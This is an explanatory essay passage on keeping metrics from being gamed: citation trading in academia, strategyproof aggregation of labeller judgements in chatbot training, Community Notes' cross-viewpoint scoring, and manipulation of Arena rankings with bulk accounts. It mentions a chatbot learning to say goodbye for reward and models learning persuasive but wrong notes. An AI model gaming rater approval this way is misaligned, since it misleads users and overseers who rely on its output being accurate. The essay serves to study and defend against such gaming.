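Universities can also reduce the reward for gaming. A group of editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment in 2012. Under its recommendations, institutions should not use journal impact factors or similar journal measures in hiring, promotion or funding decisions. They may still consider citations to individual papers, so a university could follow the declaration and still give its staff a reason to trade citations.

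Signing the declaration has not always changed what committees read. McKiernan and colleagues found many mentions of the JIF in promotion documents from several years after the declaration. Universities that sign may also have cared less about the JIF to begin with, so a simple comparison with other universities is unreliable.

The exceptions that Baccini and Petrovich found offer some indirect support for the declaration. If Belgium, Croatia and Sweden avoided a surge in self-citation because individual researchers had little to gain from it, removing citations from promotion decisions should reduce gaming even if governments still count them nationally.

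Critics fear that committees that stop using metrics will rely on personal connections and reputation. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the JIF in hiring and promotion, more than 170 Dutch academics signed a letter against the wider reform. They warned that assessment would become more arbitrary and that Dutch science would lose international standing.

The critics have some reason to worry about arbitrary decisions, since experts' ratings can depend more on the rater than on the paper. But the citation counts the critics prefer have the same weakness if editors and reviewers can influence them. Committees could reduce both problems by having several people read a candidate's best papers before seeing any metrics, although this takes much more time than comparing two numbers.

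### Making it pointless for a labeller to lie

Unlike scholars, AI developers can choose the formula that combines people's judgements. A formula is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion, whatever the others report.

Suppose five labellers are deciding how formal a chatbot should be. Their honest preferences are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each wants the result to be close to their own number. The mean and the median are both 5. If the labeller who wants 8 reports 23 instead, the mean rises to 8, but the median stays at 5. Reporting a very low number would move the median down to 4, farther from 8.

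Limiting answers to a scale from 0 to 10 would reduce how much a labeller could distort the mean, but the incentive to exaggerate would remain. The same labeller could still report 10 and raise the mean to 5.4.

Training a chatbot involves many such choices at once, which makes the problem harder. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each labeller has their own reward function, a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that labellers' comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. They define the best chatbot as the one with the highest total reward across all labellers. They show that common training methods are not strategyproof, and that a single dishonest labeller can move the result arbitrarily far from this best chatbot.

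They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method (one in which labellers can't gain by lying) produces a result *k* times worse than the best one, where *k* is the number of labellers.

An example shows where the factor of *k* can come from. Five labellers each give their own favourite answer a value of 1 and the other four favourites a value of 0. They all give a sixth, compromise answer a value of 0.99, so its total value is 4.95. If the developer picks one labeller in advance and always chooses that person's favourite answer, the rule is strategyproof, because that labeller has no reason to lie and the others cannot affect the result. But the chosen answer has a total value of only 1, about a fifth of the compromise's. The theorem shows that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a much better ratio for every set of preferences.

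Most real groups of labellers won't disagree in such an awkward way. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeller's reward function separately, takes the median of the estimates for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the data leave the estimates uncertain. If the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

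This suits paid annotators, because the developer knows who they are and each one makes many comparisons. It would be much harder to use on Arena, where the average visitor casts very few votes. A median also depends on each person reporting only once. If the labeller who wants 8 opens four extra accounts and enters 8 from each, five of the nine numbers are 8, so the median is also 8.

### Requiring agreement across a divide

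Community Notes, the system on X that adds corrections to misleading posts, deals with organised groups by asking who agrees with whom. Users write notes and rate one another's. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the scoring in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system. The software tries to predict every rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, with this formula:

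Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software works out the viewpoint scores from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, so people who usually like the same notes get similar scores. It attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and counts only the remaining approval toward a note's helpfulness score. X has generally shown a note to everyone when that score reached about 0.40.

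Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the overall average is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Ten raters with a viewpoint of +1 call a note helpful, and two with a viewpoint of −1 call it unhelpful. The note has 83% approval, but giving it a viewpoint score of 0.5 accounts for every rating, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0. Its helpfulness score is therefore 0, and X does not show it. If all twelve had called it helpful, the ratings would not depend on viewpoint, and the helpfulness score would be 0.5, enough to pass.

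Another hundred supporters from the same side would not help the first note, so this method is a good defence against a ring of like-minded people. A patient group could try to get around it by rating other notes as its opponents would, until the software classified some members as having the opposite viewpoint, but that takes far more work than casting extra votes. The drawback is that an accurate note may never appear if one side dislikes it.

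Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose letting AI models write notes while people still decide which ones appear. The ratings would then train the models to write better notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a name Tong and colleagues also use for training on citations. Unlike a citation count, which adds up approval from anyone, a note needs approval from people who usually disagree in order to appear.

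Requiring such agreement should stop a model from learning to please one faction, but it won't stop the model from learning tricks that work on everybody. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users in general rewarded it for doing so, and people on both sides of a political argument may be equally impressed by a confident tone and a neat list of links. Li and colleagues warn that if raters' idea of helpfulness does not match accuracy, a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They also worry that AI could produce more notes than volunteers can rate.

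### Logins, limits and disclosure on Arena

Arena uses more conventional measures, including logins, limits on voting speed and the right to discard suspicious votes. Discarding votes is safer than punishing the model that gained from them, because punishment would let a rival get a model removed by casting crude false votes for it.

Logins and daily limits work best together. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving a model from second place to first took 45,000 battles. If each account could enter 100 battles a day, a single account would need 450 days, and the ranking would have changed completely by then. But 450 accounts could do it in one day. At a dollar each, they would cost $450, about the same as the software for recognising the model. That might deter a casual bettor, but it probably wouldn't deter a large company.

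Making everyone log in could also drive away honest visitors who only want to compare two answers. If a login rule halved honest voting, each remaining false vote would have about twice the effect, so the rule would have to stop more than half of the false votes to make the ranking safer.

The disclosure rules that followed Llama 4 are easier to enforce because they apply to a few known companies. A company that releases a different model from the one it tested loses its place in the ranking just when a high rank would help it most.

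### What would settle the question

If Clarivate released data on journals that narrowly avoided suppression, researchers could compare them with journals just over the threshold for the next five years. The two groups should be similar, so if only the suppressed journals reduced their self-citation, the penalty would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to check whether the suppressed journals gained citations from other journals, since that would show displacement. With roughly 95 suppressions in seven years, and fewer near the threshold, they would need to combine several years' lists.

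Universities drop the JIF from hiring at different times, so researchers could compare citing habits before and after the change with those at universities that have not yet made it. To test the critics' fear that decisions become more arbitrary without metrics, each university could give the same anonymised applications to two committees that work separately. The results would support this fear if committees without metrics agreed with each other much less often than committees with them.

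A developer could test strategyproof training by offering some annotators a secret bonus for making a chatbot more formal, then training one copy on the average of all annotators' judgements and another on the median. Repeating the comparison with only honest judgements would show how much the protection worsens the chatbot when nobody is cheating. For Community Notes, researchers could train one model on total approval and another on approval across viewpoints, then ask professional fact-checkers to grade notes from both without knowing which model wrote each. If the second model's notes were no more accurate, requiring approval across viewpoints would protect against factions but not against notes that are persuasive and wrong.
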